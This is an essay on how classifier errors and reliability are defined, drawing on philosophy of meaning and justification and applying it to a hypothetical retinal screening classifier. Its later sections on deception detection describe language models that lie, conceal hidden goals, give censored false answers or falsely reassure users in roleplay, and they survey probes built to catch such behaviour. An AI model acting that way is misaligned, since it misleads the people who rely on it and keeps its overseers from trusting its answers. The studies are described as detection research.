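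Dretske saw a further problem in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dust on a lens raises the same problem, because it makes dark specks like those from bleeding, and the classifier may have responded correctly to dark specks. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, and a locked classifier has stopped learning.

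In Ruth Millikan's theory, an organ's function is to do whatever its ancestors did that explains why such organs spread. What a signal represents depends on its "consumer", the system that uses it. A frog's tongue shoots out at anything small, dark and moving, but this fed ancestral frogs only when frog food was there. Millikan calls the conditions that explain this past success "Normal", even if they were rare. Because she defines them by history, she can say that an individual frog is wrong about a pellet without referring to what frogs intend.

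Critics often object that the history gives the wrong categories. An infected fly or a nearby crow would also have spoilt the meal, so perhaps the frog's signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, creatures that enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each morning to see it. The trait spread only because the climb keeps them away from predators in the valley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts the consequence that their inner state represents the absence of predators and not red, even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of predators if they were carrying a red flag.

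Developers select one candidate model over others, so a classifier has something like Millikan's selection history. But that history can support two meanings for the model's verdicts, because developers selected it for agreeing with labels, while the consumers of its verdicts are clinics. Suppose that clinics kept it in service because the patients it flagged often had dangerously high blood pressure, which also damages retinal vessels, and treatment saved them. On a consumer-based account, "refer" could come to mean high blood pressure without any change to the weights or labels. On the first day of use, there is no clinical history to consult.

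### Which response depends on which

Fodor wanted to explain meaning without appealing to history. He proposed that "horse" means horse because one causal link depends on another. Cows at night cause people to say "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped prompting the word, cows would stop too, but people could learn to recognise cows in the dark and still call horses "horse". Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and on his account an error is a use of the word that depends on another use in this one-sided way.

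Critics ask why the dependence runs in that direction. The natural answer is that people use "horse" to talk about horses, but that is what the theory was meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Fodor's laws concern an "intact" perceiver and thinker, so he too seems to need a notion of normal functioning.

Developers can attempt Fodor's experiment on a network. They could adjust its weights until damaged retinas no longer produced "refer", then check whether dusty lenses still did. If bleeding and dust both produce "refer" by putting dark specks in the image, removing either response would probably remove the other. Neither response would then depend one-sidedly on the other, because both would depend on the response to dark specks. The test would therefore support "dark specks" as the category.

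### Disagreement and independent specification

Philip Pettit thought the missing element was a way of resolving disagreements, which a single detector doesn't have. When two people give different answers, or one person changes her mind, they usually don't accept both answers. They look for something that could have caused one of them to be wrong, such as poor light, haste or drink. Conditions are favourable if this practice gives people no reason to discount answers made in them. People can follow the practice without knowing the right answers in advance, which is how Pettit hoped to avoid circularity.

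The practice only works on mistakes that somebody eventually disputes. Berg notes that Boghossian first used his horsey-looking cow against accounts that tie correctness to a community's agreement, because if one person mistakes the cow for a horse on a dark night, everybody may well do the same. Classifiers trained on the same photographs may likewise share their errors and agree with each other. A locked classifier also cannot discount its own earlier verdicts. If anyone resolves its disagreements with other graders, it is the specialists and developers, and any resulting standard is theirs.

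Crispin Wright asked what a good specification of the conditions would have to look like. He considered statements of this form:

if conditions C hold, then a subject judges that a thing is red if and only if it is red

The claim that people in conditions C judge a thing red exactly when it is red is trivially true if C means "whatever it takes to judge correctly". Wright therefore required a substantive description of C that doesn't presuppose which things are red. Colour may meet this requirement, because we can describe daylight and ordinary eyesight without first sorting objects by colour. Wright thought that if such a claim is true in advance of any investigation, and nothing explains this better, then the best judgements partly *determine* which things are red rather than merely detect it.

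Boghossian rejects extending this idea to meaning and thought because judgements already have content, so they cannot be what brings all content into existence. The reason not to extend it to retinas is simpler. Whether an eye is bleeding does not depend on what any grader would say under any lighting, or on a classifier's verdicts. Wright's requirements on C are still useful for saying when a classifier detects damage well.

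### Warren's three conditions

The most detailed recent attempt is Jared Warren's. In 2020 he proposed that a speaker means addition by "plus" if her disposition to give the sum meets three conditions. In Berg's summary, the situation must be *normal*, meaning that nothing interferes with her general thinking. The disposition must be *general*, meaning that she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations of a certain class. Her answers must also be *stable*, meaning that the share of answers other than the sum approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts at the same problem.

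Berg doubts each of them. Oxygen affects how people think, and calling it a help and alcohol an interference seems to require knowing which thoughts are the good ones. (Warren appeals to the conditions in which human brains evolved.) Berg objects to stability with a function that agrees with quus on prime-numbered attempts and with addition on all the others. An adder departs from this function on at most 25 of her first 100 attempts, 1,229 of her first 10,000 and about 7.8% of her first million. That share keeps falling towards zero, so her answers are stable for this function too.

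Stability doesn't help us identify a locked classifier's errors, for a different reason. Repeated attempts expose slips that vary, but a locked classifier always gives the same verdict on the same photograph. Generality depends on how we group the photographs. The classifier overwhelmingly responds "do not refer" to healthy retinas in general, so the exceptions look like errors. But if we group only healthy retinas with one kind of scar, "refer" may be the overwhelming response, and the same verdicts then look correct.

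Berg draws a parallel with a person who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elm", even in good light and with a clear head, while agreeing that they are different trees. Warren's conditions imply that this person means "elm or beech" by "elm". Warren concedes that some errors may occur even when his conditions hold. Berg thinks this concession defeats Warren's account, because the conditions were supposed to define what makes an answer an error. If an error can occur when all of them hold, something else must make it one.

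### Future correction

On Cameron Buckner's forward-looking theory, a representation stands for whatever a learning system tends to track better over time as it corrects its own failed predictions. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when the light comes on. When she sees a cow, she corrects herself. Her later corrections show that her representation already stood for horses when she applied it to the cow.

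Buckner developed the theory partly for disputes about animals. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee took food that a dominant rival couldn't see and tended to leave food that the rival could see. Some researchers concluded that the chimpanzee represented what the rival *sees*, and others that it represented only an unobstructed line from the rival's eyes. The two camps agreed on the data but had been arguing for two decades about how to interpret it. Buckner hopes that the way an animal revises its expectations after a failure could provide new evidence.

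The theory depends on the observer discovering failed predictions. If the observer never sees the cow again by day, no prediction fails, and nothing rules out "horse or cow at night" as the category. Berg raises another objection to similar proposals that count only the judgements a speaker would keep after learning more, which is that what the speaker meant seems to determine which further information is relevant.

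Buckner sets aside supervised networks, which learn from labelled examples. He says a programmer or "oracle" supplies the meaning that a theory of content has to explain, since the system doesn't find its own errors. The retinal classifier is a supervised network. Even if its developers retrain it every month, the corrections come from their labels, and it receives no corrections while it is locked.

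### A definition or a claim

For a philosopher who wants to explain meaning without presupposing it, help from an oracle spoils the explanation. The director of the clinics has no such project. She can use what the specialists mean by "damaged" without explaining how they come to mean it, and this gives her a different use for normal conditions. Compare two statements, where N stands for a clean lens, a sharp picture, the original camera and an adult patient with diabetes:

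Definition: a retina counts as damaged if and only if the classifier would answer "refer" to it under N.

Claim: under N, the classifier's verdicts agree with a specialist's examination at least 95% of the time.

Suppose the clinic checks 1,000 photographs taken under N and finds that 880 of the verdicts agree with the examination. The claim is very probably false. This result doesn't affect the definition, which counts all 1,000 verdicts as correct. The claim can fail because the examination, not the classifier, determines which verdicts are right.

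The claim that a classifier is reliable under normal conditions isn't circular as long as people can check those conditions without knowing whether the verdict was right. It becomes circular if the conditions are defined as "when the classifier is functioning properly" and someone decides after the fact which cases those were. Every error can then be excluded, so a classifier with 50 errors in 1,000 photographs scores 950 out of 950, and one with 400 errors scores 600 out of 600.

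Other versions are less blatant. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors occur among 80 photographs with an eyelash across the picture. If the developers add "no eyelashes" to N, 20 errors remain in 920 photographs, a success rate of 97.8%. The new condition is legitimate, since anyone can see an eyelash without knowing the state of the retina. But the developers chose it by looking at these errors, so they need new photographs to test whether the improvement is real.

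Warren's concession does not undermine the claim. A definition of error cannot let any errors through, but the claim explicitly allows up to one in twenty, and the examination identifies them. Boghossian's objection about background beliefs does not undermine the claim either, for the same reason. It may well be impossible to list conditions that exclude every error, but the director needs only a list under which errors are rare enough.

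The claim also changes what we should say when the conditions fail. The normal-conditions proposal counted verdicts on dusty photographs as malfunctions. But if a dusty photograph shows a damaged retina and the classifier answers "refer", the verdict agrees with the examination and is correct, even though the claim gives no reason to expect a correct verdict. Dretske's doorbell example is similar. In his neighbourhood a ringing bell meant that somebody was at the door, but it would no longer mean this if people began to make doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels rang them. We would stop trusting the bell, but we would not conclude that it had always been a reliable detector of "visitor or squirrel".

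This use of normal conditions doesn't settle whether the classifier has learnt damage, dark specks or something with no name, since all of these could agree with the examination under N. It lets us say that the classifier goes wrong on a good photograph, but it doesn't explain why. The largest gap concerns the examination itself. Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes a specialist's use of "damaged" correct, and the answer cannot be that she is disposed to use the word that way. A clinic can reasonably leave that question to philosophers, but it still has to deal with specialists' mistakes, because a classifier that agrees with a mistaken specialist is marked correct.

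## Deciding what the correct label is

Developers can make specialists' mistakes rarer by designing the reference standard carefully, but they can't eliminate them.

### Building a reference standard

Most standards start from a written definition of the category. *Four Bridges* (2026) contains an unusually strict one. One AI agent in a game knows which room is deadly, and the researchers must decide whether it deceived the other agents. They apply a fixed rule based on how clearly its messages warned about the room and whether it steered anyone there. "I have a bad feeling about it" counts as a warning if it is clear which room the agent means. Giving no warning at all counts as deception, even if the agent did nothing else. Some people would choose a milder label for that case, and they can see exactly which line of the definition they would change.

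A definition for retinal photographs might specify the number and size of haemorrhages that call for the label "refer". Graders still have to find the haemorrhages, and they miss some. If each grader mislabels 10% of photographs and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three graders will be wrong on only 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all learnt from the same teacher to overlook the same kind of bleeding, they will make the same errors and voting won't correct them.

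Developers often add adjudication, in which a senior specialist decides the cases that divided the graders. This catches mistakes that at least one grader avoided, but not those that all the graders made. The adjudicator shouldn't see the classifier's verdict, because labels influenced by the classifier are a poor check on its errors. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a computer-security study, acknowledges a similar weakness in its own correct answers, which came from the scripts that generated its test incidents and may have favoured a system built on the same assumptions. It recommends that outside assessors judge the system's reports in random order, with anything that identifies the test condition removed, and that researchers publish how far the assessors agree.

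A better instrument can replace some of the graders' judgement. Optical coherence tomography images the retina in cross-section and can show swelling that a flat photograph doesn't show. Developers can also wait to see which patients lose vision. That outcome doesn't depend on how well anyone read the photograph, but it isn't the same as whether the eye was damaged when photographed, because some damaged eyes stay stable for years. Treatment prompted by the verdict may also prevent the vision loss.

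### Carelessness and vagueness

Suppose the written definition requires the label "refer" for photographs that show "widespread bleeding". A specialist overlooks a haemorrhage at the edge of one photograph and immediately changes her label when a colleague points it out. On another photograph, both count the same six haemorrhages, but only one of them calls this widespread. Asking them to be more careful would not resolve this second disagreement, because neither has missed anything.

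The rate of disagreement doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each answer "refer" to 10% of photographs, 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because they would agree on 82% by answering at random at those rates (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. It doesn't show whether the graders disagreed because they were tired or because the definition was vague.

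To find out whether graders disagree because of slips or because the definition is vague, the developers can show them the same photographs some weeks later and have them compare reasons. Slips tend to vanish on a second look, while disagreements caused by a vague definition cluster around borderline cases and persist after discussion. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) discuss this distinction for programmers in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*. A programmer who slips through fatigue knows what she should have written, whereas one who understands an instruction differently does not regard her version as a slip. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, and they add that lapses of attention sometimes converge on one type of mistake and so reveal a systematic bias.

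Extra graders and adjudication are good remedies for carelessness, but when the definition is vague, they can produce a definite label that means very little. If specialists split 60 to 40 in favour of "refer" on a photograph, about 35% of three-person panels would return "do not refer" by majority vote. The developers could instead tighten the definition, say to "more than five haemorrhages", and grade the photographs again. The new threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, but clinics can apply it consistently. If nobody has a good reason for choosing that threshold, it is more honest to record how the graders split and to report the classifier's results on borderline photographs separately.

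### Correctness as a continuing practice

Tightening a definition helps only if graders apply its words in the same way. Kripke's sceptic found nothing in an individual speaker that settles what her words require in new cases, and many readers of Wittgenstein conclude that it was a mistake to look only at the individual. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) summarises the view that a rule has force only within a practice in which people learn it, apply it and correct one another. If a standard were purely private, there would be no difference between applying it correctly and only seeming to.

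Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya apply this view to AI. They argue that symbols never fully determine how they are used, even in mathematics, and that people continue a series in the same way largely because they had similar training and belong to the same groups and culture. A definition alone is therefore not enough for a reference standard. New graders also need worked examples and correction from experienced graders. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya similarly recommend that developers show an AI system how a variety of people carry out a command in many contexts, and tell it whether its own attempts are satisfactory. They advise against explaining why, because the system could misread the explanation too.

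On this view, some new cases have no correct label yet. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya imagine a chess tournament with one minute per move, in which a player knocks over some pieces and puts them back. Officials can make a new rule about whether that time counts towards the minute, but it will have loopholes of its own. Likewise, a wide-angle camera might show bleeding at the far edge of the retina, which the original photographs never included. If specialists have never considered whether such bleeding calls for a referral, they have to decide, because they can't find the answer by checking the old labels.

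The obvious objection to equating correctness with what a practice accepts at the time is that the whole practice can be wrong, as when everybody takes Boghossian's cow for a horse on a dark night. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya themselves mention problem cases, including racially biased software in the courts and hiring systems biased against applicants with female-sounding names. They warn that a system trained on old decisions repeats old mistakes and makes them look objectively justified. If correctness were simply what the practice accepted, it would be hard to call those decisions mistakes.

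A defender of the view that graders' practice determines the correct label can reply that the practice includes its future corrections. That is reasonable when something outside the graders' agreement can force a correction. Most doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and changed their minds when evidence showed that a bacterium causes many of them. Similarly, specialists determine what "haemorrhage" means by how they use the word, but they could all be wrong about whether a particular eye is bleeding. Much less outside evidence is available for the category "suitable applicant", because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Developers should therefore treat agreement among graders as evidence that a label is correct, and check some labels against an instrument or an outcome wherever one exists.

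### Errors in published test sets

Researchers who compare classifiers often rely on public test sets whose labels they did not make. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten of the most widely used, covering images, text and audio. Trained models flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers checked them and confirmed an error in about half of the cases. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the models hadn't flagged.

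Later figures, from collections of lies told by language models, vary far more. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. A review changed about 25% of the labels, because deception is hard to tell from confusion. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, estimate that only 0.74% of the labels in their 163,016 transcripts are wrong. Their labels don't depend on whether the model meant to deceive, and in most of their examples the transcript contains the fact that the model contradicts. They filtered the labels with language models and then measured the error rate against the judgement of another language model, so any mistakes those models share would make the estimate too low.

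### Measuring a classifier against an imperfect standard

Suppose there are two categories, the classifier is right with probability *a*, and the standard is wrong with probability *e*. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A classifier that is 98% accurate, tested against a standard that is wrong 3% of the time, will score 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03, or about 95.1%. A perfect classifier will score 97%. One that is 97% accurate will score 94.2% and fail the clinic's 95% agreement requirement, although it makes no more mistakes than the standard does. If the standard's error rate, *e*, is known, the classifier's true accuracy can be calculated as (measured agreement − e) ÷ (1 − 2e).

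A 3% error rate in the reference standard distorts a classifier's measured sensitivity more when the disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease and the standard mislabels 3% of each group. It will label 97 of the diseased patients and 297 of the healthy ones as diseased. A perfect classifier flags only 97 of those 394 people, so its measured sensitivity is about 25%.

Independence is often a poor assumption, especially when the same specialists labelled both the training set and the test set. A classifier may learn their habitual mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. For example, a classifier could be wrong on 4% of photographs, including the 3% that the standard mislabels. It would disagree with the standard on only 1% and score 99%, while the classifier that is 98% accurate scores 95.1%. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in real models. With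 corrected labels, a smaller image classifier would outperform a larger one on ImageNet if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%.

If a fraction *e* of the reference labels are wrong, the classifier's true accuracy is within *e* of its measured agreement with those labels, however the errors overlap. With 95% agreement and a 3% error rate in the labels, true accuracy is between 92% and 98%. Developers who want a narrower range have to improve the labels, because grading more photographs in the same way will not help.

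### Which examples count as deception

The calculation assumes that each case has a correct label, even if the standard sometimes gets it wrong. Some AI safety researchers are building detectors for when a language model is deceiving people, and they disagree about which examples count as deception. Many of these detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while processing text.

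Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test such a detector. They are concerned with strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and wants. (They count a model as having a belief to the extent that saying so helps to predict its behaviour.)

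Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. It may have learnt only a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead, in which case it isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. They also discuss an example from MASK. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes MASK as a test set meant to show whether models knowingly contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In this example, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all the documents were secure, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction.

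Gemini was also told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was then very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, whereas models playing characters in MASK almost always dropped them when asked to stop roleplaying. Perhaps the instruction had changed what Gemini believed, so its false claim to be Qwen was honest.

Part of this dispute arises because "deception" is a vague term. Two careful people can agree on everything in the secret-agent transcript and still disagree about whether a performance counts as deception. A stricter definition could settle that, but we still wouldn't know whether Gemini believed it was Qwen.

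Many researchers ignore intent and ask only whether the model said something it believed to be false. This category is broader, because a model can do this without trying to mislead anyone. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines lying this way. A lie-detection researcher, replying on LessWrong to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, defends the approach because, for many factual statements, we can measure whether a model believes them. Smith and colleagues think that it helps, but that reflexes, roleplay and changed beliefs cause much the same problems for "knowingly false" as for "deceptive". Smith also pointed out in an earlier comment that the definition may miss a speaker who says whatever the listener wants to hear and doesn't care whether it is true.

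*AgentDecept* (2026) uses a wider category, which includes concealment and equivocation as well as false statements. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered an alarm, the probe for false statements caught 56.8% of them, while the combined detector for the wider category caught 35.9%. A reader who saw only one figure could easily misjudge how well such probes detect "deception".

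Some researchers take the label from the instruction the model received. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows one set of pairs in which the same fact, word for word, is labelled honest if the model was told to be an honest assistant and deceptive if it was told to be a deceptive one. Such labels are easy to produce and consistent, but they may describe a different category from the one intended. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise a deceptive instruction did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers.

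Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They then trained 13 models of their own, using only examples in which the model's written reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief. One kind concealed a belief about the user's gender, which they tested with tasks such as translating into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models used the trained gender in 60% of cases in one version and 78% in another. These rates are decent evidence of a belief, since some of the tasks could be answered without drawing on it.

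Cooney and colleagues admit that their method is partly circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a way of detecting a lie, so their test set can contain only lies that some method can detect. The best detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, averaged 82% across the lies and the honest answers, while two kinds of probe scored 52% and 65%. But the researchers had used written reasoning to select the examples, so this detector relied on the same evidence as the labels. They also warn that some labels may be wrong, in which case even a perfect detector would score below 100%.

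Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on hidden goals with larger probes trained mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. They tested one probe on two models that both denied having a particular goal, though only one had been trained to have it. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, although the two sets of transcripts had the same structure and showed no reasoning. The result is evidence against the idea that such models merely repeat a trained phrase, because the probe was trained on quite different falsehoods. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects belief, since the probe might be responding to some other effect of the models' training.

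Marks, Nanda and their co-authors (2026) study Chinese models that developers trained to censor political topics, rather than models trained specially to lie. These models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. These examples are more natural, but an occasional correct answer doesn't prove that the model believed it when it answered falsely.

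A probe that works on plain falsehoods may also work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues do not rule this out. But they object that nobody can check this without some examples of strategic deception whose labels are beyond reasonable doubt.

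## How reliability justifies belief, and over which cases

Once a reference standard has fixed the labels, anyone can count how many of a classifier's verdicts match them, but it's less obvious why a high count should justify believing the next verdict. The best-known answer in philosophy is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman thought this explained why perception and memory, which are mostly accurate, justify beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking, which often lead to error, don't.

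Reliabilism suits classifiers because it doesn't require the believer to understand the process that produced the belief. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) retell a story in which two bird-watchers correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert recognises it. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though she couldn't say how her brain matched the bird to her memories. Smart and colleagues think that people who rely on machine learning without understanding it are already reliabilists, even if they don't know the term.

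On Goldman's view, a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. Philosophers call this external justification, and contrast it with internal justification, which consists of reasons the believer could give. A patient could have external justification without having heard of a test set. The director of the clinics also needs internal justification, because she has to choose a classifier and can't simply see which are reliable.

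### The generality problem

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The exact chain of events in her eyes and brain that causes her belief happens only once, but only a repeatable type of process can tend to produce truths. Her chain of events belongs to endlessly many types, including seeing, judging a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). The last type is generally unreliable, since most solid obstructions aren't transparent. The generality problem is that reliabilists must say which type counts before their theory implies whether Smith's belief is justified.

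Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general rule, give plausible results, and not covertly rely on some other standard, as a type like "belief based on adequate evidence" would. They think the prospects of finding one are "worse than bleak".

They also mention the separate task of specifying which situations count towards a type's reliability. For this they borrow William Alston's formula that a reliable process yields mostly truths over a wide range of situations of the sort we typically encounter. The formula is vague, but this rarely matters for eyesight, which works well across most of the range on any reasonable reading. A classifier, however, can work very well on one set of cases and very badly on a slightly larger one.

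### Buijsman's case for a smaller range

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman has made the fullest argument from this fact. He considers a user who believes a classifier's judgement about a picture without seeing the picture. Reliabilists usually assume that every use of a process counts toward its reliability, either in the actual world or in some set of possible worlds. Buijsman argues that almost every classifier is unreliable by this standard.

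A classifier accepts any grid of pixel values of the right size, and the great majority of such grids look like static. The retinal classifier has only two answers, so it will give one of them even to static or a photograph of a cat. Counting only realistic photographs doesn't guarantee reliability either. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues showed an image classifier pictures of vehicles in different positions. It recognised them perfectly in typical poses but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Image models have improved a great deal since then, but any classifier without a "none of these" answer still has to mislabel static. Reliability can also change over time. Programs that forecast demand for goods worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic abruptly changed what people bought.

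Still, people seem to get justified beliefs from classifiers that do well on the inputs they actually receive. If so, Buijsman concludes, reliability must be a rate over some smaller set of cases. A sceptic could reply that nobody is justified in believing a classifier, but much of perception would not meet the same standard. For example, some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, which works in their habitat but would fail in many others.

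Buijsman argues that the leading solutions to the generality problem don't let us keep the full range of settings and describe the process more narrowly. A narrower description would matter because "believing this classifier" may be unreliable while "believing this classifier about photographs from the original camera" is reliable in every setting. Juan Comesaña sorts processes by the evidence behind the belief, and the user's evidence is always that the computer gave a certain verdict. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson sort them by how people ordinarily describe them, and people would just say that she believes it because the computer said so. Jack Lyons sorts them by the steps of the believer's thinking and whatever systematically alters those steps, but a change of camera alters the classifier's accuracy without altering her thinking.

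James Beebe's solution allows narrower types. He divides a type whenever some factor changes the chance of a true belief, and stops when no such factor is left. Critics reply that the dividing stops only when every type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies by adding. Among positive whole numbers this works only for 2 × 2, so if we narrow the type to "adding to find 2 × 2", the method is perfectly reliable. This is much the same circularity that threatened normal conditions.

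Buijsman's reply relies on the user's ignorance. A nurse who checks the camera model and focus before believing a verdict has different evidence from someone who believes whatever is on the screen, and she reasons through different steps. Comesaña's and Lyons's rules then give her a narrower process. A list of operating conditions can therefore serve part of the purpose Buijsman gives to the range, provided that somebody checks those conditions. It can't serve the whole purpose, because two patients who pass the checks may still differ in some unchecked way that affects accuracy.

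### Why not normal circumstances?

In Peter Graham's account, justification depends on a process's reliability only in normal circumstances, meaning those in which it acquired its function of producing true beliefs. For a bird's eyesight, those are roughly the circumstances in which the bird evolved or learnt to see. Buijsman accepts that a trained classifier has a function in Graham's sense, but he can't identify its normal circumstances.

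It is hard to define normal circumstances as those that resemble the training data, because developers can easily leave out ordinary cases, and when they do, we blame the data and don't call the missing cases abnormal. It is also hard to define them as the circumstances the designers intended, because designers can intend a system for tasks it can't do, and it can do well at tasks they didn't expect. The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, probably didn't foresee many of the tasks it turned out to do well, and it would be odd if that made users unjustified in relying on it for those tasks.

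The remaining meaning of "normal" is the everyday one. Here Buijsman uses a 2018 audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Accuracy was about 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for black women, the worst-served group. A follow-up audit the next year found that the companies had cut these errors considerably. All of the faces were normal in the everyday sense, so an accuracy rate over normal faces would average the two groups together, understating how far to trust the program about a white man and badly overstating how far to trust it about a black woman.

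Buijsman therefore drops normality and limits the range of cases in two other ways. First, the cases should match the content of the belief. For the belief that a picture shows a hammer, we should count the cases in which the classifier outputs "hammer" and those in which "hammer" would have been correct, so that missed hammers count against it. Accuracy varies a lot between categories, so a classifier's success with teapots is no reason to believe its classifications of printers. Second, the cases should be similar to the actual input. We should count only those we could reach by small, plausible changes to it, such as a slightly different face but not a face with a third eye.

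Buijsman adds that success within the range must not be an accident. David Henderson and Terry Horgan imagined a woman, Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes every yellow building is a barn. By chance, all the yellow buildings in her district are real barns, while many of the other buildings are barn façades. Her record there is perfect, but we wouldn't call her beliefs justified. Buijsman suggests that a classifier's success isn't accidental where its developers trained it on similar cases, though he leaves a full account of accidental success to later work.

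### One verdict and four ranges

The hypothetical retinal classifier shows how much the choice of range matters. A 34-year-old woman has her eyes photographed with the original camera model, and the classifier's verdict is "refer". Suppose the clinics have checked 10,000 verdicts against the reference standard, and the director calls a process reliable if it is right at least 90% of the time.

| Cases counted | Number | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
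|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs, from two models of camera | 10,000 | 8,800 | 88% |
| Original camera only | 8,000 | 7,600 | 95% |
| Original camera, patients under 40 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| The same, if either the verdict or the correct label is "refer" | 130 | 30 | 23% |

The verdict comes from a reliable process in the second row and an unreliable one in the first, third and fourth, although the woman, her photograph and the classifier are the same in each.

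The last row applies Buijsman's limit on content. Among the 500 younger patients, the classifier correctly flagged 30 damaged retinas, missed 10 and raised 90 false alarms. The figure falls so far because the limit removes the 370 healthy people the classifier correctly cleared. The figure for this range of cases is close to what the woman wants to know. It is less useful to the director, who also benefits from the correct verdicts it leaves out.

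Similarity is harder to define. The woman resembles other people under 40, but her photograph may look more like sharp, well-lit photographs of people twice her age, on which the classifier may be right 96% of the time. Both groups consist of cases similar to hers. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

A formula doesn't remove the choice. Buijsman mentions one from work on explaining automated decisions, which adds up the differences between two cases after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

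distance = sum over all features of (difference in the feature ÷ typical spread of the feature)

Suppose the features are age and years since the diagnosis of diabetes, and the woman is 34 and has had diabetes for 15 years. Patient B is 38 and has also had it for 15 years. Patient C is 34 and has had it for 20. In a general clinic, where the typical spread is 10 years for age and 5 for time since diagnosis, B is at distance 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 and C is at 5 ÷ 5 = 1, so B is more similar to her. In a clinic for young adults, where the spread in age is only 2 years and the other spread is unchanged, B's distance rises to 4 ÷ 2 = 2 while C's stays at 1, so C is more similar. Someone has to choose the two features and the population used to calculate the spreads.

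The distance between two images is a poor guide to how similar the situations are. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, the situation would have been almost the same, but the pixels would no longer line up and the two images could be very far apart. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the distance between the images would be zero, although the situations are very different.

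Buijsman doesn't say who should choose the measure. Developers who have already seen the results shouldn't, since with enough features to pick from they could probably find a group of similar cases that makes almost any verdict look reliable. They could instead fix the measure before testing and base it on features that might affect accuracy for a known reason, such as the camera's sensor or changes in the eye with age. They could also publish the rate for several ranges so that patients and clinics can see how much it varies. Very narrow ranges are less useful because we learn almost nothing from a rate calculated from ten similar patients. The aim of these steps isn't to find a single correct measure.

 

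### Computational reliabilism

Buijsman describes what would justify belief in a verdict, but the director also needs evidence that a particular classifier meets that standard. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, calls his answer computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithmic system produced it, and a system is reliable if it tends to give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people have to look for what Durán calls reliability indicators.

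Some indicators concern technical performance, such as how the developers collected the data and whether the outputs match independent observations. Others concern the science built into the system, including its concepts and the expertise of the people who made it. A last group concerns other researchers' later attempts to replicate the results and their debates about whether the results fit what is already known. Durán doesn't think any one of these is enough.

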